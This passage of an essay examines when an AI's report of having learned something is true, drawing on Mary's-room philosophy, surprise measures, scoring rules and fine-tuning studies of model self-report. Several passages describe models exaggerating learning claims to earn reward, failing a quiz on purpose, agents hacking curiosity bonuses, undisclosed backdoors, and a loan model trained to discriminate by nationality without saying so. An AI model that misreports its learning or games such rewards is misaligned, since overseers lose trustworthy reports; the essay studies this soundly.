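Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson question whether know-how differs from factual knowledge. They think knowing how to imagine red means knowing that a particular method is a way to imagine red. If so, an agent that reports a new ability is also reporting knowledge of a fact. Yuri Cath replies that Mary could already have known that fact in a theoretical form. After her release she knows it in a practical form, which is a new state of knowledge of the same fact.

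### An encounter, or a new concept

Conee thinks Mary gains acquaintance, a third kind of knowledge distinct from factual knowledge and know-how. In her room she could know every fact about the quality of red experiences, including which brain states have it. But she was not acquainted with that quality, because the most direct way to be aware of it is to have the experience. Brie Gertler objects that a physicalist cannot explain why having an experience is the most direct way to be aware of its quality. One possible answer is David Papineau and Katalin Balog's suggestion that a thought about an experience can contain the experience itself, as a quotation contains the words it quotes. On the acquaintance view, an agent that says it has learned something is right if it has experienced red, but wrong if it has only recorded a new kind of input.

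Most physicalists prefer to say that Mary learns an old fact under a new concept. Someone may know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is one, although both names refer to Venus. Similarly, Mary already knew about red experiences under a physical concept, and seeing red gives her a second concept of the same thing. She has gained knowledge, but she would be wrong to say that she had discovered a new fact.

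The comparison with Venus also creates a problem, because the planet's two names pick it out by different properties, being visible in the morning and in the evening. If Mary's two concepts work the same way, her new one needs its own property, which seems to be the non-physical kind that physicalists wanted to avoid. Brian Loar replied that the new concept picks out the experience directly, because the experience triggers it. His critics doubt that a trigger can explain how an experience is present to the mind.

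Ball rejects a different part of the view, the claim that some concepts are available only to people who have had the relevant experience. He argues that Mary can share other people's concepts of colour experience by belonging to their language community, even if she understands the concepts less well. Alter, in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, replies that the knowledge argument then needs only modest changes. In his version, Mary goes from borrowing the concept to mastering it.

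Yetter-Chappell's *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism* raises an objection that bears more directly on machines. Defenders of the old-fact view usually say that even a perfect reasoner could not work out, by thought alone, that the two concepts refer to the same thing. Yetter-Chappell describes a computer that could do the equivalent of working this out. It stores a file describing each relevant state it can be in, and it can also place a current state itself inside another file. Suppose the state is a triangular pattern of active circuits, and its description is a grid of zeros and ones forming the same triangle. The computer compares the two and finds that they match.

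A lookup table could also pair the state with the word "triangle", but it could just as easily pair it with the wrong word. The computer's comparison depends on the structure of the state, so if one corner of the triangle moves, the match fails unless the description changes too. Yetter-Chappell then imagines a conscious Mary with this wiring. When she sees red, she forms a new concept and immediately judges that it refers to the state described in her textbooks. This judgment may be only a hunch, because the comparison happens outside her awareness. Yetter-Chappell replies that people know basic rules of logic are valid without being aware of how they reach that judgment. On this account, the way human minds are built prevents people from matching their experiences to physical descriptions. The argument assumes that physicalism is true, so it cannot refute Jackson's original view.

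Martha's search for what she had learned failed because it could not access her visual processes. The computer makes its state available for comparison, so a learning detector built this way could express its discovery by reporting "I have entered the state described in this file".

### RoboMary prepares for colour

In *Sweet Dreams*, Dennett denies that Mary lacks any knowledge. If she really knew everything physical about colour vision, he argues, she would know what red looks like and would not be surprised to see it. A few dozen words can tell someone who has never encountered a triangle what to expect, and Dennett asks why a few billion words could not do the same for red. He says the difficulty of describing red is irrelevant, because the argument against physicalism works only if describing red is impossible.

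To show how knowledge could be enough to work out what seeing colour is like, Dennett describes RoboMary, a Mark 19 robot. She has the usual hardware for colour vision, but her cameras are black and white. Mark 19s share a code for a million shades. RoboMary studies it and writes software that adds colour to her camera images. When she looks at a ripe banana, the software looks up the code for that yellow and puts it into the right pixels. She compares the numbers in her registers with those of other Mark 19s and corrects any differences. When colour cameras replace her old ones, she notices no difference and has to check that they are there.

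Some readers will object that robots have no colour experiences. Dennett answers that this assumes materialism is false, since on his version people are robots of a sort. A more damaging complaint is that RoboMary gave herself colour experiences ahead of time. Dennett therefore adds a lock that removes every colour value from her registers, so that she can neither see nor imagine colour. She then prepares in four steps:

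1. She looks at a ripe tomato, which appears grey, and records her total reaction, state A, across thousands of internal settings.
2. She builds a complete model of herself in spare memory, without the lock.
3. She works out how the model would react to seeing the tomato in colour. She calls this reaction state B.
4. She finds every difference between the two states and adjusts herself until she is in state B.

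State B is the state that an experience of red would have caused, including all the ways she would be disposed to react afterwards, but it is not itself an experience of red. Dennett concludes that she now knows what it is like to see a red tomato and will learn nothing when the lock comes off.

Alter, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, objects that RoboMary has used physical facts to put herself into a state that already contains the knowledge of what red is like, rather than deducing it from those facts. He compares two ways of finding the sum of a trapezoid's angles. One person proves from Euclid's axioms that it is 360 degrees. Another thinks about the axioms while using a device from the future that puts the brain into the state of someone who knows the answer. Both end up knowing the sum, but only the first has deduced it. Dennett responded that the objection relies on an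 "improbable and extravagant distinction" between deduction and other ways of using knowledge to enlighten oneself. Alter answers that this distinction is what is in dispute, because Jackson argues that nobody could deduce what red is like from physical facts.

Alter's objection defeats RoboMary as a reply to Jackson, because RoboMary's last step changes her in a way that reasoning alone does not. Beaton (2005), in *What RoboDennett still doesn't know*, also rejects Dennett's reasoning but finds a deeper flaw. He thinks the dispute depends on whether Dennett is right that there is "no fact of the matter" about what subjective experience consists in.

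For reports of learning, the timing of RoboMary's change matters most. She has no new learning to report on release day, and both Dennett and Alter can accept that. If she learned what red is like, she did so earlier, when she moved from state A to state B. The report "I have learned something" could have been true then, but it would be false on release day.

Dennett also describes Swamp Mary, who has never seen anything red. A bolt of lightning happens to put her brain into the state that seeing a red rose would have caused. When she is shown her first rose, she reacts as if she had seen many, and she may even seem to remember one. If she says she learned what red looks like from an earlier rose, that is false, even if she does know what red looks like.

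### mAIry's unavoidable change

RoboMary can put herself into state B because nothing stops her from editing herself. Armstrong (2019), in *mAIry's room*, considers what happens when an agent may lack that power. He starts with reward, the number that tells a learning agent how well it is doing. Two agents can each see both rewards, but each treats the other's as just another observation. Its own reward also changes its estimates directly. In a method called temporal-difference learning, an agent estimates the value V(s) of each situation s. When an outcome surprises it, it revises its estimates for the situations that led there:

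V(s) ← V(s) + α δ e(s)

Here δ is how far the outcome differed from the prediction, α is the learning rate, and e(s) is smaller for situations further back. Suppose α is 0.1 and e(s) starts at 1 and falls by a tenth with each step back. An outcome 10 points better than predicted then raises the latest estimate by 1, the one before it by 0.9 and the one before that by 0.81. If the other agent receives the surprise, none of these estimates has to change.

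mAIry is a neural network in Mary's position that has never seen purple. It can identify the node that would become active if it did, and can predict which inputs would activate the node and how its weights would change as a result. If mAIry can modify itself fully, it can activate the node and make those changes in advance. Seeing a purple flower then adds nothing. Without that power, mAIry sees its first purple flower and the changes spread through its network. It predicted them perfectly but could neither trigger them beforehand nor prevent them afterwards. Armstrong compares this to Mary's "wow".

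Armstrong concludes that qualia, the felt qualities of experience, are real, physical and distinct from pure information. The example supports the weaker claim that predicting a change in oneself is different from undergoing it. It does not show that undergoing the change produces knowledge. If mAIry can predict its new weights exactly, it can in principle calculate every answer that the changed network would give. Seeing the flower might let it give those answers without the calculation, which would be a new ability of the kind Lewis described. mAIry's weights have certainly changed, but the claim that it has learned a fact about purple needs more support. RoboMary and a mAIry that cannot modify itself may know equally much about colour, but only mAIry has something to report on release, because only RoboMary could act on her own internal state.

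### Facts that come from sensor variables

Neither machine shows why an agent would take a change in itself for the discovery of a special fact. Schwarz (2019) argues in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* that an efficient design for perception would give the agent this impression.

The design solves the problem of interpreting ambiguous evidence. A pattern of light on an animal's eye might come from a snake or from a stick that looks like one. An animal that left such a stick in the grass should usually conclude that it is seeing the stick, but in a place where it left nothing, it should worry about a snake. Evolution could not simply link the pattern to "snake", because the same pattern has to produce different beliefs.

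Schwarz solves this by adding *sensor variables* to the agent's model of the world, as is standard in artificial intelligence. A stimulus always sets its sensor variable to the same value, whatever the agent believes. Adjustable probabilities connect this value to ordinary variables, such as whether a snake is present.

For example, suppose the value is 7, and that snakes and sticks each produce it 90% of the time, while empty grass never does. The agent's beliefs might change like this:

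| | Before looking | After the sensor variable reads 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it left a stick | Stick 60%, snake 1%, nothing 39% | Stick 98%, snake 2% |
| Where it left nothing | Stick 1%, snake 5%, nothing 94% | Stick 17%, snake 83% |

The agent remains uncertain about the snake in both places, but in both it is completely certain that the variable reads 7. It cannot tell from this what is happening physically in its sensors. If a stimulus releases the chemical glutamate and the agent does not know this, it will not find out by receiving the stimulus. Under its model, the value 7 could go with any physical state. The agent therefore seems to have direct access to a fact that is separate from all the physical ones.

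An agent could avoid this by describing each stimulus in physical terms, but that would be very inefficient. An eye with a million receptors, each able to distinguish ten kinds of light, has 10^1,000,000 possible input patterns. Schwarz suggests that the brain first compresses the input into features such as edges, shapes and colours, and that the sensor variables stand for these features. The agent may then reuse them to describe objects, representing a tomato as having a colour defined by its place among the agent's own visual features. *Imaginary Foundations* (Schwarz 2018) calls the extra dimension of the agent's beliefs "imaginary". This dimension is there to help the agent update its beliefs about the world, and does not describe a further part of the world.

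Schwarz then imagines Bob, an entirely physical agent with this design, who burns his fingers and says a sentence that his language ties to the resulting value. Schwarz is inclined to call the sentence true, because Bob is in the state in which speakers of his language are supposed to say it. If a sentence is about whatever normally causes people to say it, Bob's is about activity in his brain and is again true. But Schwarz prefers a stricter theory of meaning, on which an ideally rational speaker would recognise when two sentences mean the same thing. Bob could know every physical fact and still coherently doubt his sentence, so on that theory it describes no physical fact and is neither true nor false.

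When the agent first sees red, a sensor variable would take a value it had never had before. The agent becomes certain of something new in its model, although that certainty alone rules out no physical possibility. It can also adjust the probabilities that connect the new value to red objects, which would help it recognise them later. The agent's report of learning could therefore refer to the new value or to the new skill. Researchers with access to its internals could check both, but they would find only a number and some altered probabilities, not the special fact that the agent seems to have discovered.

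This does not prove that there are no special facts about experience, because the same design would lead an agent to believe in them whether or not they existed. Schwarz's case against them rests partly on how poorly they fit with the rest of science. He also points out that people do not find the link between feelings and bodily events completely arbitrary. It would be very strange if burning one's fingers felt like looking at a red flower. His design can explain why feelings seem separate from bodily events but not arbitrarily linked to them, because the variables are logically separate from the events but exist to help the agent detect them.

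### When the report is true

The positions give different verdicts on an agent that already knows every relevant physical fact and then sees colour for the first time:

| Position | What the agent gains | "I learned something" | "I learned a new fact" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson's original view | A non-physical fact | True, if it has experiences | True, if it has experiences |
| Lewis, Nemirow and the later Jackson | Abilities to recognise, remember and imagine | True of an ability | False |
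| Acquaintance | A first encounter with a quality | True of the encounter, if it has experiences | False |
| Old fact, new concept | A new way to think about a known fact | True | False |
| Dennett | Nothing, if it has already worked out what colour is like | False | False |
| Armstrong | Weight changes it could predict but not trigger | True of a change in itself, and perhaps of an ability | Not shown |
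| Schwarz | A new sensor value and new links to it | True in ordinary usage | Strictly neither true nor false, if the "fact" is the sensor value |

The plain report can be false on three of these positions. On Dennett's view, it is false if the agent has already done all of RoboMary's work. Martha has not done all of it, since she has predicted her reaction to colour without putting herself into the state that colour would cause. On Jackson's original view and the acquaintance view, the report is false if the agent has no experiences, and Martha's mechanism leaves open whether she has any. Her report is therefore safer to call unsupported than false, unless she claims to have found a new fact. Real machines never start with complete knowledge, so a new input can also teach them ordinary facts, and Dennett accepts that anyone in normal circumstances would learn something from seeing a new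 colour. Researchers can check for those facts by comparing the machine's answers before and after the input, and for new abilities by comparing its performance. Neither comparison can show whether the machine has gained the non-physical fact or the acquaintance that some philosophers attribute to Mary.

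## How a report of learning can be made to match belief change

A learner could compare its own answers before and after an input, as researchers do, and report only the differences it found. Its learning detector would then need a signal that tracks belief change. Surprise is an unreliable signal, because a learner can find an input very unexpected and learn nothing from it.

### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

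*Surprisal* measures how improbable an observation was. If a learner gave the observation D a probability of P(D), its surprisal in bits is

−log₂ P(D).

An event with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 carries 10.

*Bayesian surprise* measures how far the observation moved the learner's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define it over all the hypotheses M that the learner considers possible:

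Σ P(M | D) log₂ [P(M | D) / P(M)].

P(M) is the learner's belief in a hypothesis before the observation, and P(M | D) is its belief afterwards. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if no belief changed and grows as the new beliefs move away from the old ones.

Suppose two learners see a coin land heads. The first knew nothing about the coin and considered every bias equally likely, a belief written as Beta(1,1). The second started with the same belief but had already seen 99 heads and 99 tails, so its belief was Beta(100,100). Before this toss, both gave heads a probability of one half.

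| | Newcomer, Beta(1,1) | Veteran, Beta(100,100) |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of one head | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Estimated chance of heads, before and after | 50%, then 66.7% | 50%, then 50.2% |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.28 bits | 0.0036 bits |

A detector based on surprisal would report the same amount of learning in both, even though the newcomer's beliefs changed more than 70 times as much.

Bayesian surprise equals the surprisal of the observation minus the surprisal that remains under the learner's new beliefs. The remaining surprisal is the average of the observation's surprisal under each hypothesis, weighted by the learner's new belief in that hypothesis. Bayesian surprise is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 for the newcomer and 1 − 0.9964 = 0.0036 for the veteran. The veteran's remaining surprisal is high because the veteran is almost sure that the coin is fair, and knowing that a coin is fair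 does not help predict the next toss.

Television static is a more extreme case, which *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls the "snow-screen paradox". Any particular pattern of random dots is very improbable, but a viewer who knows the screen is showing static learns nothing from the next pattern. Itti and Baldi make the same point about any observation that is equally improbable under two rival hypotheses. If its probability is 0.001 under both, its surprisal is about 10 bits and its Bayesian surprise is zero.

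Researchers can compare figures for Bayesian surprise only if they compute the divergence in the same direction. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) measures it from the old beliefs to the new ones, which would give the newcomer 0.44 bits instead of 0.28.

*Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) describes a more serious problem with Bayesian surprise. A learner with a lot of data becomes "stubborn", so the measure can miss a rare but important anomaly. One variant avoids this by comparing the learner's beliefs with a beginner's. That may detect anomalies better, but it would be a worse measure of learning. If an experienced learner's beliefs hardly changed, "I learned almost nothing" is a true report, even if the learner should have learned more.

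People seem to respond to both surprisal and Bayesian surprise. Itti and Baldi tracked the eyes of eight people watching video clips and found that 72% of their gaze shifts went to places with above-average Bayesian surprise, which the researchers calculated from simple features such as colour and motion. According to *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities*, surprisal is associated with activity in the parietal cortex in brain scans, and Bayesian surprise with activity in the medial frontal cortex.

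Martha's detector resembled Bayesian surprise more than surprisal, because it responded to how much her beliefs changed. Engineers building curious machines often chose surprisal instead.

### When noise looks like learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns which ones bring reward. When rewards are rare, designers often add a bonus for curiosity. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the surprisal of the agent's next observation. The reasoning was that an agent predicts badly where it still has something to learn. This worked well in many video games. With no reward except the bonus, an agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.*

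The bonus fails if the unpredictability never goes away. Even an agent with a perfect model of a random process keeps receiving the bonus, because the next outcome stays uncertain. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing random images and never leaves. Burda and colleagues put such a television in a nine-room maze and let the agent change the channel. Agents with the curiosity bonus usually learned to reach the goal every time when there was no television. Adding the television made them learn much more slowly, though some still succeeded eventually.

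An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck on unpredictable sights even when nobody has added a television to the maze. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) put agents in randomly generated mazes with no rewards and scored them on the area they covered. The standard controls included a gun. Averaged over 30 runs, an agent driven by prediction error scored 72, while one with no curiosity bonus scored 191. The curious agent had learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed the picture in ways it could not predict. Without the gun it scored 87, against 217 for the agent with no bonus. The researchers suspected that it was lingering near walls with varied textures, where a small turn changes the view most. Their own method, which rewards an agent only for reaching places several steps away from anything it remembers,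 scored 475 with the gun available.

These agents made no reports, but if engineers had used the prediction-error signal to trigger reports, the agents would have claimed to learn something new with every shot.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, proposed a remedy long before these experiments. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes how it developed. In 1990 he rewarded his agents for prediction error. In 1991 he rewarded them instead for *improvement* in prediction, because noise would otherwise attract them forever. A 1995 version based the reward on the divergence between old and new beliefs, which Itti and Baldi later named Bayesian surprise.

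Schmidhuber states the principle in terms of compression, since a learner that predicts its data well can also store it in fewer bits. The reward is

C(old model, history) − C(new model, history),

where C is the number of bits that a model needs to encode everything the learner has observed so far. If the learner finds a pattern that cuts this from 1,000 bits to 900, it earns 100. A dark room earns nothing because the learner soon predicts it perfectly, and white noise earns nothing because no model can shorten it. Both models must be tested on the same history. Otherwise, a run of easy observations would look like progress, just as a student's marks might rise because the second exam was easier.

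Later work gives the remedy qualified support. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) trained a second network to estimate the error that the previous version of the agent's model would have made, and rewarded the agent when the current model did better. They needed the estimate because comparing the current model with a single earlier one can give a negative result even when the agent has learned something. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that this reward is zero exactly when the agent's beliefs about its model have not changed.

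In one test, an agent drove a car in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The table gives the share of possible positions and speeds that three kinds of agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| What the agent's bonus rewards | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in prediction | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Prediction error | 90.9% | 12.8% |
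| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |

Improvement in prediction held up far better against noise than prediction error did. But four of its six rivals explored more than it did when there was no noise, and its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is small, given that there were only five runs and their results varied widely. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) takes another approach, subtracting an estimate of the noise from the prediction error. In the same test, that method's coverage fell from 33.0% to 13.2%. Hou and colleagues still describe the noisy TV as an open problem.

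A learner's beliefs can change without its predictions improving. A learner that accepts a convincing lie changes its beliefs a great deal and predicts worse. A detector that measures improvement would miss this change, so designers have to decide whether "I learned something" should mean that the learner's beliefs changed or that they improved.

Neither measure identifies what the learner learned. Schmidhuber notes that people looking at art may feel progress without being able to say which of their memories has become simpler. Like Martha, they can tell that something has changed but can't say what it is.

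### Paying for true reports

A learner with a good signal of its own learning may still misreport it. Developers train language models partly by rewarding some answers over others. Suppose they give a model 1 point whenever it says it has learned something and 0 when it says it has not. A model that assigns only a 1% chance to having learned anything still gets the point by saying yes. It scores highest by saying yes every time, so its reports give no information about whether it learned anything.

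A *proper scoring rule* removes this incentive. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score.

The Brier score, one of the best-known strictly proper scoring rules, gives a forecaster a penalty of (r − x)², where r is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Suppose a learner failed a quiz before a lesson and now believes it has a 0.7 chance of passing.

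| Stated probability | Loss if it passes | Loss if it fails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 |

If p is the learner's actual belief and r is its report, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when the report equals the belief. Overclaiming and underclaiming by the same amount increase the expected loss equally.

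Some rules that look fair lack this property. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) introduces the subject with a rule that rewards forecasters with the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, the learner would expect 0.58 points for reporting its true belief of 0.7 and 0.70 points for claiming to be certain, so it would do better by exaggerating. The logarithmic rule, which sets the loss equal to the surprisal of the outcome, is strictly proper. The learner's expected loss is 0.88 bits if it reports 0.7 and 1.10 bits if it reports 0.9.

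All these rules need an outcome that someone can check, such as a quiz result, and a claim like "I have grown from this conversation" doesn't specify one. If developers score such a claim by whether a reader finds it convincing, they reward convincing claims whether or not they are true. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) adapts scoring rules to peer review, where no later event settles whether a review was right. For learning, though, developers can usually create an outcome by testing the learner before and after.

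Even when a report can be scored against an outcome, a scoring rule reveals beliefs only under certain conditions. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that ordinary scoring rules assume forecasters who are neutral about risk and who value a point equally whatever happens. A chatbot that also earns reward for pleasing its user has another reason to claim success. A learner can also influence the outcome, unlike someone forecasting the weather. It could fail the first quiz on purpose so that a later pass looks like learning. It could also avoid learning and correctly predict no change, which would give it an expected loss of zero.

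A good score also does not prove that the learner knows anything about itself. If a learner learns from 10 of every 1,000 conversations, it can get an average loss of about 0.01 by always stating a 1% probability that it learned. Its reports would need a lower loss than this to show that it can tell which conversations changed it.

### A detector that checks before it reports

Martha's detector forms the thought "I just learned X" before it has found X. A better detector would treat its signal as a reason to look for a change:

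1. Before the input, it puts a fixed set of questions to the learner several times and saves the answers.
2. After the input, it puts the same questions again, in the same words.
3. It discards any difference that also appears in a copy of the learner that did not receive the input.
4. It reports the differences that remain, giving the old and new answers.
5. If its signal indicates an internal change but no differences remain, it reports "something in me changed, but I find no new fact". With no signal and no differences, it says only that it found no change in what it checked.

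When Martha first sees colour, her answers about which objects are red and which numbers specify cherry red stay the same. The redesigned detector would reach the last step and report a change but no new fact. When she hears that the villain is the hero's father, her answer to "who is the hero's father?" changes, and she can report exactly what changed.

Researchers have already built the questioning part for language models. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes scientific hypotheses and tests them on existing data. The system prompts a model many times to judge whether a hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the results, and turns the answers into Beta distributions like those in the coin example. If 3 of 10 answers are "true" before the results and 9 of 10 are "true" afterwards, the distribution for the model's belief moves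 from Beta(4,8), with an average of 0.33, to Beta(13,9), with an average of 0.59. The system counts this as a surprise because the average crossed 0.5.

The last condition, that the average must cross 0.5, stops the system from reporting a change in belief when it has only asked more often. Since the system adds the second set of answers to the first, a model that says "true" 3 times out of 10 on both occasions goes from Beta(4,8) to Beta(7,15), and the divergence is above zero although the answers have not changed. But the condition also makes the system miss a model that goes from leaning towards a claim to being nearly certain of it.

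The saved answers also have to be recent. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, found that AutoDiscovery kept comparing new beliefs with the model's beliefs from before any discoveries, so it could count one finding several times in slightly different forms. They repeated the comparison after giving the model the 25 most similar earlier results, and counted a surprise when the average belief moved by at least 0.3. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell from 85.1 to 53.3. They call the missing 37% spurious, but this is a net figure, because adding the earlier results also created some new surprises. Human experts reviewed some of the original surprises and judged that earlier findings were already relevant to 30% of them in neuroscience and 25% in social science.

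A report of learning should compare the learner's current beliefs with a record of its beliefs from the start of the period the report covers. For a report on the last toss, that record comes from just before the toss, and for a report on the whole day, it comes from that morning. If the newcomer sees a head and then a tail, its beliefs move by 0.28 bits and then by 0.38, but they end up only 0.18 bits from where they started, so adding the steps would exaggerate what it had learned overall.

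The unchanged copy in step 3 helps prevent chance differences from being counted as learning. Suppose the detector compares answers to 200 questions, and random variation alone makes an unchanged learner's answer look different 5% of the time. After an input that taught nothing, it would still find about 10 differences. Repeating those 10 questions with fresh samples from both the learner and the unchanged copy would reduce this to about one false difference in every two such checks.

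Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, propose a similar control for agents built on language models, because what a model already knew can be mistaken for something it has just learned. After a set of observations, the agent's predictions about new cases should improve more than those of an agent that did not see them. Their other test clears the agent's context window. If the improvement then survives only when the agent's saved notes are kept, it depends on those notes. An agent with a detector that ran this test could report where its new knowledge is stored, and avoid promising to remember something that will be lost when the conversation ends.

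The redesigned detector, like any before-and-after quiz, needs no privileged access. An outsider can therefore repeat its comparison, which makes its reports easier to trust.

The main drawback is extra computation. Each check asks the learner many questions several times, and keeping track of earlier findings takes more computation still. In a longer run, giving the model every earlier result instead of the 25 most similar took more than eight times as much text, and Agarwal and colleagues found that it worked slightly worse. The questions can also change the learner, because in a chatbot they enter the context window and may hint at the answers. The detector can avoid this by questioning separate copies of the learner. The report also comes later than Martha's, after the search has finished.

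A greater weakness is that the detector finds only changes that its questions cover. If an input changes the answers to 1% of all possible questions, 200 random questions will miss every change about 13% of the time. If it changes 0.1% of the answers, they will miss every change about 82% of the time. Saving a copy of the earlier learner helps, because the detector can then write questions based on the input and test both versions with them. This is practical for a language model, whose weights can be saved as a file. But questions about the input will not reveal side effects on unrelated subjects.

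A list of factual questions can also miss new abilities. Schmidhuber describes learning to juggle three balls, which he kept in the air for about one second at first, then two, then four. His answers to every question about juggling could have stayed the same throughout. To detect that kind of learning, the detector would have to save performances as well as answers, and someone would have to guess in advance which skills might change.

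## Experiments that train in a behaviour and then ask the model what it learned

Researchers can test a model's reports of learning by fine-tuning it on examples that show a behaviour without describing it, then asking about the behaviour in a new conversation. For instance, they can train a model to prefer risk by giving it many choices between a small sum for certain and a 50% chance of a large one, with the gamble always marked as the right answer and never described as risky. Once the model gambles on choices it has not seen before, the researchers ask it whether it prefers risk or safety.

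The model is questioned in a new conversation, so it can't reread its earlier choices and describe them, as any reader could. It also can't repeat a description from the training examples, because they contain none.

### Risky choices and insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues introduced this design in a 2025 paper, *Tell Me About Yourself*. Models trained to gamble could then describe themselves as risk-seeking, and models trained to write code with security holes could describe their code as insecure. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments with Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose weights anyone can download. They also repeated a word game in which the model tries to get someone to say a secret word without saying it first. The models' descriptions of themselves matched their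 training 100% of the time for risk, 82% for code, and 72% and 68% for the secret words "ring" and "spring".

A model could often guess correctly on a question with two options, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", but a further test suggests that the models were doing more than guessing. The researchers took the internal change that made a model describe itself as risk-seeking and applied it while asking about code. The model then described the code as insecure in at most 22% of its answers, so the change did not simply make it admit to any fault.

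One of the questions about risk begins, "We have fine-tuned you to behave in a particular way". It tests whether a model can identify what it learned, but not whether it can tell that it learned anything. Given this prompt, a model that had learned nothing would have no reason to deny learning, so the question provides little evidence about false reports of learning.

A model needs very little internal change to report a taste for risk. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter on risky or safe choices and examined its effect on the activations of Gemma 3 12B. The adapter added nearly the same list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, whatever the text was about. Adding a fixed vector without the adapter worked just as well. In the model trained on safe choices, the vector pointed towards words such as "cautious"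 and "lowering". Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a representation of caution and that training strengthened it, which changed both the model's choices and its description of itself.

They tried and failed to reproduce another of Betley and colleagues' results. They trained models with a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The models gambled when the trigger was present and played safe when it was absent, almost without error on new examples. But the trained models did worse than the original model on questions about whether they had a backdoor. This is a clear case of missed learning, though it may be specific to this model or training method, since Betley and colleagues had obtained better results.

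### Preferences that common sense cannot supply

A model can report a taste for risk by choosing between two words. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for something much harder to guess. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed in five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each one. The character preferred the option with the higher total,

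w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each w is a weight and each x is the amount of that attribute on a common scale.

Suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight of 60 and ceiling height a weight of −50, and ignores everything else. A flat that scores 0.9 for area and 0.8 for height gets 54 − 40 = 14. A flat that scores 0.6 and 0.1 gets 36 − 5 = 31, so Macbeth chooses the smaller flat with the lower ceiling. The training data included 50 choices by each character but not the weights.

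The researchers then gave the models 50 new choices per character and calculated which weights would best explain their answers. These weights correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the models had learned the preferences well. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without stating a decision. The reported weights correlated with the weights calculated from the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

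The random weights matter because most people like high ceilings. If Macbeth did too, a model could describe ordinary tastes and appear to know its own. With random weights, Macbeth is as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. But the models had not learned the weights perfectly, so they might have kept some ordinary tastes and guessed those. To check, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had not been trained on the characters. Their answers correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so guessing explains very little of the result.

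The reports still accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights (the square of the 0.54 correlation), so a report about any single attribute could easily be wrong. Someone with the training examples could probably calculate the weights more accurately from the choices, so the result does not show privileged access as Binder and colleagues define it.

Training improved the reports. The researchers fine-tuned the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters, tested them on the other 50, and then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people, about 0.80. Reports also improved for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not implanted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

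The models had therefore learned more than the answers for particular characters. They may have learned to report how they decide, or partly how to use the scale from −100 to 100. The new characters are also a weaker test of self-knowledge, because ordinary tastes could shape both the choices and the reports. Blandfort and Pawar found narrower benefits when they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models sometimes got better at predicting that behaviour, but the gains did not extend widely to other behaviours. The training also changed the behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) instead leaves the fine-tuned model fixed and trains a separate adapter to produce the report.

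### Learning without mentioning it

Plunkett and colleagues asked their models directly about the implanted preferences. A model that isn't asked may never mention what it has learned. In *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study posted on LessWrong in 2025, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on loan applications. They rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model wrote out its reasoning before each recommendation, but the reward did not depend on the reasons it gave.

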